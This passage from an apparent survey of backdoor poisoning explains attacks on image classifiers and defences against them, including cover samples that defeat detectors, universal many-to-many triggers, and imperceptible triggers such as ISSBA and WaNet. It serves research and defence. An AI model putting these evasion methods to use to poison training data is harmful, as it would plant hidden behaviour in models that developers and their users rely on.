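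Developers often flip and crop images at random during training, which moves or cuts off a pattern in one corner. This made the trigger almost useless, but copying the pattern into all four corners solved the problem. The attackers could also make the pattern much fainter if they poisoned at least 300 images. Using the full-strength pattern at test time raised the success rate to nearly 100% in every case where the faint pattern had worked more than 20% of the time.

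Such images may still appear near the top of the loss ranking, since the attacker chose the perturbations to raise a classifier's loss. But a person who opens one sees a bird labelled "bird" and has little reason to remove it.

### Finding a second group inside a class

Researchers had meanwhile looked for defences that would not depend on a person judging each label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, assumed that the victim trains a network on data from an outside source. If the attacker has labelled planes as birds, the class "bird" contains two groups of images. The groups overlap in their raw pixels, but training amplifies the trigger, so they move apart in the network's latent representations. The defence has five steps:

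1. Train a network on the whole data set, including any poison.
2. For each class, compute the latent representation $\mathcal{R}(x_i)$ of every sample with that label, and subtract the class average $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}$.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which the results vary most. This is their top singular vector.
4. Give each sample the outlier score $\tau_i = \big((\mathcal{R}(x_i)-\widehat{\mathcal{R}})\cdot v\big)^2$.
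5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have added, and train a new network on the rest.

Suppose that 5,000 real birds lie between −2 and 2 along $v$, centred on 0, and that 250 mislabelled planes lie at 10. The class average is then about 0.5. No bird scores above 6.2, while every plane scores about 90.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with triggers such as a single pixel or a small X. The attacker in each case took images from one other class. These are four of the results with 250 images added to the target class:

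| Target class | Attack success before removal | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Same test on a network trained without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The filter missed the largest number of poisoned images where the backdoor was weakest. This makes sense because a trigger the network has barely learned does not move an image's representation far. The 57 poisoned images left in the bird class were too few to plant the backdoor again.

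A curator who uses this method does not know which class is the target, so must remove 375 samples from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of the removed samples are clean. On CIFAR-10 this did no visible harm, and the retrained networks still classified 92–93% of clean images correctly. The curator must also guess an upper limit for the number of poisoned samples.

The method depends on the two groups having clearly different averages. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate them if

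$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \;\geq\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average representations of clean and poisoned samples, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of either group in any direction. If 5% of the class is poisoned, the averages must be about 11$\sigma$ apart, and at 1% about 24$\sigma$. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so the method can work with less, but the formula shows why a small amount of poison is harder to find.

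Clean-label poison can fail to produce this gap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on correctly labelled images with no visible trigger. The test specified which class was poisoned, and the filter flagged 135 images in that class. For most of the class pairs tested, the flagged images included none of the 100 poisoned ones, although a random choice would have included more than a dozen. Developers of defences have still kept adapting the method, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models trained on program code.

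**Activation clustering.** *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* also starts from a network trained on the suspect data. The researchers recorded its last hidden layer's outputs for each sample and reduced each set to ten numbers. They then split each class in two with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns every sample to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing.

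K-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the curator still has to decide whether one of them is poison. The researchers tried three tests:

- **Size.** Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, and at worst 70/30. In a class with 15% poison, one group usually held about 15% of the samples.
- **Fit.** The silhouette score measures how well two groups describe the data. It was at most 0.11 for clean classes and usually higher for poisoned ones, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.
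- **Reclassification.** The curator trains a new network without the suspect group and lets it classify that group. If $l$ samples receive their given label and $p$ receive the most common other label, a ratio $l/p$ below 1 indicates poison.

Reclassification was the most reliable method. In one poisoned digit class, the new network assigned 1% of the suspect group to its labelled class and 90% to its true class. The ratio was 0.01, compared with about 15 for the same class without poison.

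With 10% of each digit class poisoned, the clustering assigned 99.97% of the samples to the correct group, compared with 58.6% when raw pixels were clustered instead. The clustering made no errors on traffic signs or on film reviews, where the attacker had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The curator needs no trusted data, and can repair the network by giving the poisoned samples their true labels and training a little longer.

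The poisoned samples made up 10% to 33% of a class in these experiments. The 75 images that were enough for Tsipras and colleagues are only 1.5% of a CIFAR-10 class, and the original results don't show that k-means would isolate such a small group. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the groups also separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

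The reclassification test in effect checks the label automatically, so it probably works less well on clean-label poison. A new network that has never learned the trigger should classify a group of stamped birds mostly as birds, matching their label, and the test would then pass the group as clean.

### Testing the trained model instead

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues considered a user who has a finished model and some clean samples but not the training data. They reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's chosen label. Making a clean model classify every image as "airplane" requires large changes to the images, but if the model has a backdoor for that label, a change the size of the trigger is enough.

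They therefore treated every class in turn as the possible target and searched for the smallest trigger that would send all images there. The candidate trigger consists of a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, whose values between 0 and 1 determine how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. If $A(x,m,\Delta)$ is the image with this trigger applied, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\ell\big(y_t,\,f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big)+\lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X,$$

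where $X$ is the set of clean images and $|m|$ is the sum of the mask values. The first term rewards a trigger that works and the second a trigger that is small. The search adjusts the weight $\lambda$ so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images.

This gives one trigger size $s_t$ per class. The anomaly index compares each size with the median, using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance of the sizes from their median:

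$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|s_t-\text{median}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot\text{MAD}}.$$

If the median size were 90, the MAD 15 and the smallest trigger 12, the index would be $78/22.2 \approx 3.5$. Wang and colleagues considered a class infected if its trigger was unusually small and its index was above 2.

They tested six models with backdoors. Four came from dirty-label poisoning with 10–20% of the images mislabelled, and two from a different attack that tampers with an already trained model. All six had an index above 3, and the six matching clean models were all below 2. The method also produced some false alarms. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it correctly found the infected class but also flagged 23 others.

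The reconstructed trigger also helps remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues pasted it onto some clean images, kept the correct labels and trained the model briefly on them. In the four dirty-label models, the success rate of the original trigger fell from at least 97% to between 0.14% and 6.7%. Training on clean images without the trigger left the success rate above 93%.

Neural Cleanse works best if the trigger is small, the backdoor is universal and few classes are infected. On 32 × 32 pixel images of traffic signs, the anomaly index failed to reveal white squares larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. It was also unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own backdoors. To detect partial backdoors, Wang and colleagues proposed searching every pair of source and target classes separately. This worked in a small test with digits, but it multiplies the computation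 by the number of classes.

**STRIP.** Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, moved the check to the moment when someone uses the model. The defender blends the incoming image with $N$ clean images and gives all the blends to the model. An ordinary picture of an 8 blended with a 5 or a 3 confuses a digit classifier, but if the 8 carries a trigger, the answer remains the target label. The statistic is the average entropy of the model's answers,

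$$\mathbb{H} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i},$$

where $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives class $i$ for blend $n$, and $M$ is the number of classes. The entropy of a single answer is 0 when the model is certain, 1 when it is torn equally between two classes and about 3.3 when it gives ten classes the same probability. The formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend, not whether its answers differ from blend to blend.

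The defender computes $\mathbb{H}$ for clean images, chooses a threshold that only 1% of them fall below, and rejects any input with a lower $\mathbb{H}$. Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on five combinations of data set and trigger, all with relabelled training images. At that threshold, STRIP missed no triggered images in four of them and 1.85% in the fifth, which used a small square on handwritten digits. It also detected a see-through Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image, although Neural Cleanse tends to miss triggers that large. The check took 6.1 milliseconds per image, compared with 4.6 for classification.

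STRIP depends on the backdoor being universal, because the trigger must determine the model's prediction whatever the input is blended with. Gao and colleagues built a partial backdoor and concluded that a defender without examples of triggered inputs would probably not catch it. The basic form of Neural Cleanse has the same weakness, which later source-specific attacks exploited.

Neither defence examines the labels of the training data, so correct labels alone would not hide a backdoor from them. However, STRIP only rejects inputs and leaves the poisoned samples in the training set.

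### How many labels are wrong in honest data

The main reply to Tsipras and colleagues is that mislabelled samples are common and usually accidental. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured their frequency in ten well-known data sets. An algorithm flagged samples whose label disagreed with a model's prediction. Five paid workers then looked at each flagged sample, or at a random selection of them in the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

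| Data | Share of wrong labels | Wrong labels in 50,000 samples at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.15% | 75 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.54% | 270 |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 1.35% | 675 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2.90% | 1,450 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5.83% | 2,915 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 10.12% | 5,060 |

The average error rate over all ten sets was 3.3%. This is a minimum, since the workers never saw errors that the algorithm had missed. The rates come mostly from test sets, and those in training data may differ.

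If CIFAR-10's training images have the same label error rate as its test images, about 270 of them are mislabelled by accident, nearly three times the 100 that Tsipras and colleagues poisoned. Finding one truck labelled "bird" therefore does not prove an attack, and a supplier can plausibly call it a mistake.

Each further mislabelled sample makes honest error a weaker excuse. Honest errors tend to confuse things that look alike. Northcutt and colleagues point out that a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled as a cheetah than as a CD player. The usual dirty-label attack puts the same label on images of every kind. If CIFAR-10's honest errors were spread evenly, each class would have about 27, and another 100 in one class would raise its count almost fivefold. A curator who tallied confirmed errors by label would notice, even if the trigger were too faint to see. The attacker could relabel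 only cats as dogs to make the errors look more natural, but the count for dogs would still be high.

Whether a company can afford inspection depends on the size of the data set. Northcutt and colleagues' algorithm flagged 275 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and 54 of those turned out to be mislabelled. At that rate, a curator would have to check about 1,400 of the 50,000 training images, which would take about 7,000 judgements with five workers per image. Most companies could afford that. The algorithm flagged 6.8 million of QuickDraw's 50 million sketches, which would require 34 million judgements. Northcutt and colleagues checked 2,500 of the flagged sketches. QuickDraw also contains an estimated 5.1 million honest errors, so a few hundred poisoned sketches would be unlikely to stand out near the top of a loss ranking.

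The objection is therefore strong for small, carefully labelled data sets and much weaker for large, noisy ones. In their 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues similarly write that dirty-label poison is often the easiest kind to detect with filters such as spectral signatures and activation clustering, but that many poisoned samples may escape detection in large or poorly curated data sets.

### What clean-label attackers need today

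Clean-label attacks have become easier since 2019. Tsipras and colleagues mostly assumed that the attacker knew the victim's training method and had similar data for every class. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues, 2025) studies a supplier who has data for only the target class and knows nothing about the victim's model. This could happen when a plant-recognition project buys photographs of each species from a different region.

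Their attacker selects images that are already hard to learn instead of distorting them. A freely available pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, and the attacker stamps the trigger on the images whose features lie furthest from the rest of the class. As with the perturbed images of 2019, the victim's network then relies more on the trigger. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the target class stamped, the attack succeeded more often the harder the chosen images were to learn. That test ranked the images with a model trained on all the classes, whereas the actual attack uses the pretrained network.

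Abbasi and colleagues cite Narcissus, a 2023 clean-label attack that needs only examples of the target class and has a high success rate even when very little of the training data is poisoned. But they find that clean-label attacks typically require more elaborate optimisation, more knowledge of the victim's model or extra data. Nguyen and colleagues consider dirty-label attacks more effective than clean-label attacks for the same number of samples.

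For an attacker who controls the labels, the choice between wrong labels and a clean-label attack depends mainly on what the curator will do with the data. If the curator only measures the model's accuracy, wrong labels are no disadvantage, and a few dozen stamped images may be enough. If someone will look at even a few hundred flagged samples from a fairly clean data set, a clean-label attack is probably worth the extra work.

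## From 2019: backdoors that work on one class only

STRIP and Neural Cleanse rely on a trigger that works on almost any input, and activation clustering relies on poisoned samples forming a separate group. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) broke both assumptions in *Demon in the Variant*. Their attacker, who only supplies data, plants a partial backdoor whose trigger works only on images from a chosen source class.

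Relabelling images of only one class does not confine a backdoor to that class. Tang and colleagues showed this on GTSRB, a collection of about 39,000 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They stamped a small box on 200 images of one class (0.5% of the training set) and gave them the target label. The trained network assigned that label to 99.6% of stamped images from the source class, but also to 54.6% of stamped images across all classes and 98.7% of stamped images that showed no traffic sign. The network had mostly learned that the box means the target class, and no stamped image in the training data had a different label.

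### How cover samples restrict the trigger

The contradiction has to come from cover samples, which are stamped images of other classes with their correct labels. Tang and colleagues call poisoning with both mislabelled images and cover samples a targeted contamination attack, or TaCT. They kept the mislabelled images at 2% of the traffic-sign data, about 800 images. Without cover samples, a similar number of mislabelled images had made the backdoor activate on roughly 60% of stamped images. With 0.1% cover samples, about 40 images, the trigger still worked on 97.0% of source-class images but on only 12.1% of images from other classes. The rate for other classes fell to 4.8% with 0.6% cover samples and hardly changed as more were added.

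An example with three classes shows why so few images have such a large effect. Suppose a network distinguishes stop, yield and speed-limit signs, and gives each clean sign a score of 6 for its real class and 1 for each of the others. The attacker wants it to classify stop signs with a yellow sticker as speed-limit signs.

The simplest backdoor adds a fixed bonus of 8 to the "speed limit" score whenever the sticker is present. A stop sign with the sticker then scores 9 for "speed limit" and 6 for "stop". A yield sign with the sticker also scores 9 for "speed limit" and 6 for "yield", so the backdoor is universal.

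Now the attacker adds yield signs with the sticker and the label "yield". The bonus has to be above 5 to change the answer for stop signs and below 5 to leave yield signs alone, which is impossible. The network needs something that responds to the combination, such as a neuron that computes

$$h = \max(0,\; s + t - 1),$$

where $s$ is 1 for a stop sign and $t$ is 1 if the sticker is present. The result is 1 only if both are, and the network can add $8h$ to the "speed limit" score.

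| Image | Label in training | Answer with a fixed bonus | Answer with the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | stop | stop | stop |
| Stop sign with sticker | speed limit | speed limit | speed limit |
| Yield sign | yield | yield | yield |
| Yield sign with sticker | yield | speed limit | yield |

In another possible solution, the sticker lowers the "stop" score, which leaves "speed limit", the runner-up for stop signs, with the highest score. In every solution, the model's output depends on both the sticker and the sign.

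The softmax calculation from section 2 also explains why so few cover samples are enough. With the fixed bonus, the network gives "speed limit" a probability of about 0.95 for both kinds of stickered sign. A cover sample pushes that score down with a force of 0.95, while a mislabelled stop sign pushes it up with a force of 0.05. One cover sample can therefore offset about twenty mislabelled images, which happens to match the ratio of 800 to 40.

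The conflict between the two kinds of stamped image makes the backdoor harder to learn. According to *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), this undermines defences that rely on a network learning poisoned samples before clean ones, because a weak backdoor can reverse that order.

TaCT also worked on larger data sets. With 2% mislabelled images and 1% cover samples, the box trigger succeeded about 98% of the time on a 1,000-class photograph collection and on a face-recognition set. Accuracy on clean images stayed within 0.3 percentage points of that of networks without a backdoor. The weakest of the four triggers Tang and colleagues tried succeeded 81–85% of the time.

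### Why the earlier defences fail

STRIP blends images together, which weakens the source-class features that a partial backdoor needs. Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern that works on every class, and a partial backdoor has none. SentiNet, another defence of the time, cuts out the part of an image that determined the model's answer and pastes it onto other images, where a partial trigger mostly does nothing. Activation clustering fails because the representation of a poisoned image now depends on the sign as well as the trigger. In Tang and colleagues' plots, the poisoned images mixed with genuine images of the target class.

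They set each defence to catch 95% of the attacks and counted the false alarms:

| Defence | Traffic signs, universal | Traffic signs, partial | CIFAR-10, universal | CIFAR-10, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| SentiNet | 0.1% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| STRIP | 1.8% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |

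STRIP does better on CIFAR-10, probably because the dataset has only ten classes, so more of the images STRIP blends in come from the source class. Tang and colleagues also tested STRIP using only source-class images for blending, an advantage no real defender would have, and its false-alarm rate on traffic signs was still 54.2%.

*CASSOCK* reports that the pair-by-pair version of Neural Cleanse detected only 41% of models with ordinary partial backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 46% on traffic signs, even though the defender knew the backdoors were partial.

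### SCAn: what normal variation cannot explain

The last row of the table is Tang and colleagues' own defence, the Statistical Contamination Analyzer (SCAn). It treats the latent representation $r$ of an image as the sum of two parts,

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the same for all images of class $t$ and $\varepsilon$ is the variation between them. Photographs of different traffic signs vary in similar ways, such as lighting and angle, so SCAn assumes that $\varepsilon$ follows the same distribution in every class. A poisoned target class contains two kinds of image, and so has two centres, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The curator looks for them as follows:

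1. Compute the representations of the training data and of a small clean set with the trained network.
2. Estimate from the clean set how widely, and in which directions, images of one class normally spread. This is the covariance matrix $S_\varepsilon$.
3. Divide each class into two groups, starting at random, then recompute the centres and reassign the images until the groups stop changing.
4. Measure how much better two centres fit the class than one:

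$$J_t=\sum_{r}\Big[(r-\mu_t)^{\top}S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_t)-(r-\mu_{j})^{\top}S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_{j})\Big],$$

where $\mu_j$ is the centre of the group that contains $r$.

5. Compare the classes with one another, using the median and the median absolute deviation, and report any class whose score is a large outlier.

The matrix $S_\varepsilon^{-1}$ expresses each distance in units of normal spread. Suppose the representations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction, because of lighting, and 1 in another, and that the poisoned images lie 4 away from the genuine ones in the second direction. Spectral signatures uses the direction of largest variation, so it would measure lighting and miss the poisoned images. SCAn measures the gap as four standard deviations. If 100 of 1,000 images are poisoned, the gap contributes about 1,000 · 0.1 · 0.9 · 4² = 1,440 to $J_t$. A clean class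 of the same size would still score about 640 from a cut along one direction, because any cloud of points can be cut in half. SCAn therefore compares classes instead of using a fixed limit for $J_t$.

Tang and colleagues used up to 10% of the data as the clean set, but 0.3% was enough in one test. SCAn still worked when up to 17% of each class in the clean set was poisoned. But with 1% clean data, it began to miss infected classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers with different targets. It needed 18% clean data to find 21 infected traffic-sign classes. Once more than half the classes are targets, the median comes from infected classes, although the attack then becomes visible in other ways. On the 1,000-class photographs, clean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.1%.

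SCAn also needs poisoned images to examine. When it checks inputs one at a time, it needs about 50 of them before it becomes reliable. Its assumption about variation does not always hold exactly. Classes for people photographed both as babies and as adults scored higher than other clean classes, though still well below infected ones. Tang and colleagues tested only images.

SCAn did less well in the later *CASSOCK* experiments, where it detected 64% of data sets with ordinary partial backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 61% on traffic signs, and at most 35% of those with refined versions. The weaker result on ordinary backdoors may be due to the smaller amount of poison, which was 5% of the source class, or 250 CIFAR-10 images, compared with the 1,000 that Tang and colleagues had used.

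### How partial the backdoors are in practice

Partial backdoors are harder to build well than universal ones. Miah, Vu and Bi (2026), in *T-Backdoor*, planted them using data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures. Their triggers change only the timing of a recording, for example by delaying it. They call partial backdoors "sample-specific", although most papers use that term for triggers whose pattern changes from image to image.

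| Study | Data | Success on the source class | False activations on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Traffic signs | 98.0% | 4.7% |
| *CASSOCK*, ordinary version | CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 13.7% |
| *CASSOCK*, ordinary version | Traffic signs | 93.4% | 15.1% |
| Luo and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 97.75% | 2.3% |
| Miah and colleagues | Event-camera recordings | 79–84% | 27–41% |

With false activation rates of 27–41%, the trigger would often work for the wrong person or object, and a partial backdoor would lose much of the secrecy that attackers choose it for. The best results in the table show that attackers can avoid this with ordinary patches on photographs.

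Detection has also improved for defenders who have only the finished model. *Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) alters an image step by step away from its own class, without choosing a target class, and records which class the network switches to and how quickly. A backdoor speeds up the switch, so defenders don't need to search every pair of classes. In a face-recognition network with 83 celebrities, the method found 99% of the infected classes for a *CASSOCK* backdoor. Retraining with the reconstructed trigger reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.22%. But an improved version of Neural Cleanse also found 95% of the infected classes in this test, so the backdoor was probably easier to detect than those in the original *CASSOCK* experiments.

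### Other combinations of triggers and targets

Universal and partial backdoors are two of several ways to connect source classes, triggers and targets. For an input of class $y$, the main variants are:

| Variant | Effect of the trigger |
|---|---|
| Universal, or all-to-one | Every class becomes $y_t$ |
| Partial | Source classes become $y_t$, others stay $y$ |
| All-to-all | Each class has its own target, such as $y+1$ |
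| Several triggers, one target | Any of the triggers produces $y_t$ |
| Several triggers, several targets | Trigger $k$ produces target $y_k$ |

An all-to-all attack, such as the one on digits in *BadNets*, needs no cover samples because no class is exempt. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) describes LOTUS, an attack that divides samples into groups and gives each group its own trigger for the same target. Gao and colleagues noted in 2020 that relatively few studies had considered attacks with several triggers.

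Attacks with several targets work well if the network can distinguish the triggers. Miah and colleagues delayed recordings by three to five different amounts, each with its own target, and poisoned 20% of the data in total. Average success was above 99% on all three data sets. When they used different numbers of swapped frames as triggers instead, average success with five targets was only 58–68%.

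### Reaching every class with one attack

In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, "universal" refers to the target classes as well as the source classes. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum call such a backdoor "many-to-many" because the attacker can make the model assign any input to any class by choosing the right trigger.

Schneider and colleagues gave each of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes a patch made of a grid of 30 black and white squares. They used a publicly available classifier to measure how similar the classes were, and gave similar classes similar grids. What the network learns about one grid then helps it with others, whereas it would have to learn each random patch separately.

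| Poisoned images | Share of training set | Related patches | Random patches | Related patterns blended over the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 5,000 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 2.1% | 74.9% |
| 8,000 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 100% | 92.9% |

The percentages on the right are attack success rates averaged over all 1,000 classes; guessing would achieve 0.1%. The claim that poisoning about 0.15% of the data can reach every class therefore holds for visible patches, with roughly 80% success, but not for blended patterns. At the same poisoning rate on a dataset with 6,000 classes, average success was 47.3%.

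With 2,000 poisoned images in total, each class contains only two of them. ImageNet has about 1,280 images per class, and at the error rate that Northcutt and colleagues measured, about 75 of those would have wrong labels by accident. A curator who counted mislabelled images per class would not notice two more.

Protecting only the sensitive classes does not help much either. Schneider and colleagues put one poisoned image in each of 100 classes and varied the amount of poison in the other 900. As they added more poison to those 900, the attack's success on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70%.

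They also tried four ways of removing the backdoor, using 1% of the data as a clean set and allowing accuracy to fall by at most 2%. None reduced the attack's success rate by more than 10 percentage points. Neural Cleanse is poorly suited to this attack because it looks for one unusual class, and here every class is a target. Retraining on clean images removed the backdoor completely only when it used about 40% of the clean data, or 512,000 images. All these networks were trained from scratch, and Schneider and colleagues did not test large pretrained models that a developer adapts with poisoned data.

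## From 2020: triggers that people cannot see

Cover samples help a backdoor escape tests of the trained model, but a curator who opens the training images can still see the trigger, such as a white square in the corner. Attackers therefore looked for triggers that a network learns easily but a person overlooks.

A pattern can only be made so small or faint before the network struggles to learn it. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), which hid text inside images, a short text was harder for people to notice but also harder for the network to learn. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (2022) likewise notes that a very slight change hardly plants a backdoor at all.

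Three attacks from 2020 and 2021 changed how the trigger is made. All three are still dirty-label, because the poisoned picture has the wrong label even when a good imperceptible trigger leaves it looking untouched.

### Input-aware triggers

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, gave every image its own trigger. A second network, the generator $g$, looks at an image $x$ and produces a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which determines where the pattern covers the image:

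$$B(x,g(x)) = x\odot(1-m)+p\odot m, \qquad g(x)=(m,p).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The trigger made for one image should not work on another. To teach the classifier this rule, the attacker treats each training image $x$ with label $y$ in one of three ways, using a second, randomly chosen image $x'$:

$$(x,y)\mapsto\begin{cases}(B(x,g(x)),\,y_t) & \text{with probability } 0.1\\ (B(x,g(x')),\,y) & \text{with probability } 0.1\\ (x,y) & \text{with probability } 0.8.\end{cases}$$

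The first line is ordinary dirty-label poisoning. The second puts the trigger of $x'$ on $x$ and keeps the correct label. These samples work much like cover samples, except that they tie the trigger to a particular image instead of a source class.

The generator could ignore the image and draw the same pattern every time. A further loss term prevents this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}=\frac{\|x-x'\|}{\|g(x)-g(x')\|}.$$

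This penalty becomes large when two different images receive similar triggers. Without it, the generator settled on one pattern. The first two lines of the training rule then required different answers for the same input, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 10%, no better than guessing.

The attack has two limitations. The attacker must train the generator and the classifier together, and a data supplier doesn't control training. The triggers are also visible, and Nguyen and Tran themselves called them unnatural.

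### ISSBA: a code hidden in the image

ISSBA, the attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, needs access only to the data. It borrows from steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside other material:

1. The attacker chooses a short string, such as the name of the target class.
2. The attacker trains two networks together. An encoder writes the string into an image, and a decoder tries to read it back.
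3. The encoder writes the string into some of the training images, and the attacker gives these images the target label.
4. The victim trains a classifier on the data in the usual way.
5. To use the backdoor, the attacker runs a new image through the encoder.

The encoder and decoder minimise a sum of four losses,

$$2.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pixel}}+1.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{perceptual}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}}+1.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{code}}.$$

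The first three keep the encoded image close to the original, and the last penalises errors in the recovered string. The encoder adapts the code to each image, so the added noise varies even though the string is always the same.

Training the encoder took between 3.7 and 7.6 hours, and encoding an image takes 0.2 seconds. An encoder trained on faces worked just as well on ordinary photographs, so the attacker does not need the victim's data to build one.

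The researchers judged the images natural-looking but did not test this on people. Their similarity score for the photographs corresponds to a typical change of about 11 in each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255. A white square blended in at 10% strength changed the images much less by that score, yet the researchers found it obvious on dark backgrounds, so such scores are a poor substitute for asking people.

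### WaNet: bending the whole image

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) moves an image's existing pixels instead of adding anything to it. People are bad at noticing slight distortions of shape, but networks detect them easily. The attacker creates one warping field $M$, which specifies a small shift for each pixel, and applies it to every poisoned image.

The field starts from a coarse grid of $k \times k$ control points, each with a random horizontal and vertical shift:

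$$P=\psi\big(\text{rand}_{[-1,1]}(k,k,2)\big)\cdot s, \qquad \psi(A)=\frac{A}{\text{mean}\,|A|}.$$

Dividing by the mean absolute value makes the average shift equal to $s$. Smooth interpolation (written $\uparrow$) then extends the grid to the full image, and a clipping function $\phi$ keeps every shift inside its borders:

$$M=\phi(\uparrow P).$$

Nguyen and Tran used $k=4$ and $s=0.5$, so the control points move by half a pixel on average in each direction. A pixel that takes its new value from halfway between neighbours with values 100 and 140 becomes 120. No single change stands out, but together the changes bend every picture in the same way.

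Networks trained on these images did not learn the bend at first. They responded to tiny pixel errors that the warping had left behind. Nguyen and Tran therefore introduced a "noise mode", in which some images receive a disturbed version of the field and keep their correct labels:

$$(x,y)\mapsto\begin{cases}(\mathcal{W}(x,M),\,y_t) & \text{with probability } 0.1\\ (\mathcal{W}(x,M+R),\,y) & \text{with probability } 0.2\\ (x,y) & \text{with probability } 0.7.\end{cases}$$

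Here $\mathcal{W}$ applies the warp and $R$ is a random shift for each pixel. Both kinds of warped image contain pixel errors, so only the exact field $M$ predicts the target label.

Cinà and colleagues list WaNet and the input-aware attack under outsourced training because both papers assume that the attacker trains the model. WaNet depends less on this assumption, since a supplier can warp and relabel images before training, as Luo and colleagues did in the experiment described in section 1.

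The table gives the results for universal backdoors. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which Nguyen and Tran sorted into eight classes by whether the person wore makeup, was smiling and had an open mouth.

| Attack | Data | Mislabelled images | Altered images with correct labels | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | MNIST | 10% | 10% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
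| Input-aware | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 10% | 99.3% | 94.7% |
| Input-aware | German traffic signs | 10% | 10% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| ISSBA | ImageNet, 200 classes | 10% | none | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| ISSBA | Faces of 100 people | 10% | none | 100% | 96.5% |
| WaNet | MNIST | 10% | 20% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 20% | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| WaNet | German traffic signs | 10% | 20% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
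| WaNet | CelebA | 10% | 20% | 99.3% | 79.0% |

Networks trained without poison reached 85.8% and 97.3% on the two ISSBA data sets, so the backdoor cost less than one percentage point.

WaNet is the only one of the three with a proper human test. Nguyen and Tran mixed 25 traffic-sign photographs with their 25 warped versions and asked 40 people, who had first learned how the attack works, which were genuine. They mistook 38.6% of the warped images for genuine, compared with at most 8.7% for four earlier kinds of trigger. Guessing would give 50%, so people who know what to look for can still detect many warped signs, for example by noticing that a round sign is not quite round. A curator who has never heard of WaNet would probably notice fewer.

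### Which assumptions of earlier defences fail

Neural Cleanse looks for a single small pattern, but input-aware triggers and ISSBA don't have one because their trigger changes with the image. WaNet uses the same warp on every image, but no small patch can imitate it. Neural Cleanse did not detect WaNet on any of the four data sets.

SentiNet, which relies on a compact trigger, located white squares in the ISSBA experiments but not the ISSBA noise, which covers the whole picture.

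STRIP relies on a trigger still working after the defender blends another image over it. Blending changes the image that an input-aware trigger was made to match, and it disrupts WaNet's smooth warping. In both cases, the network's predictions became as uncertain for triggered images as for clean ones, so STRIP could not distinguish them. ISSBA was also harder for STRIP to detect than ordinary patches.

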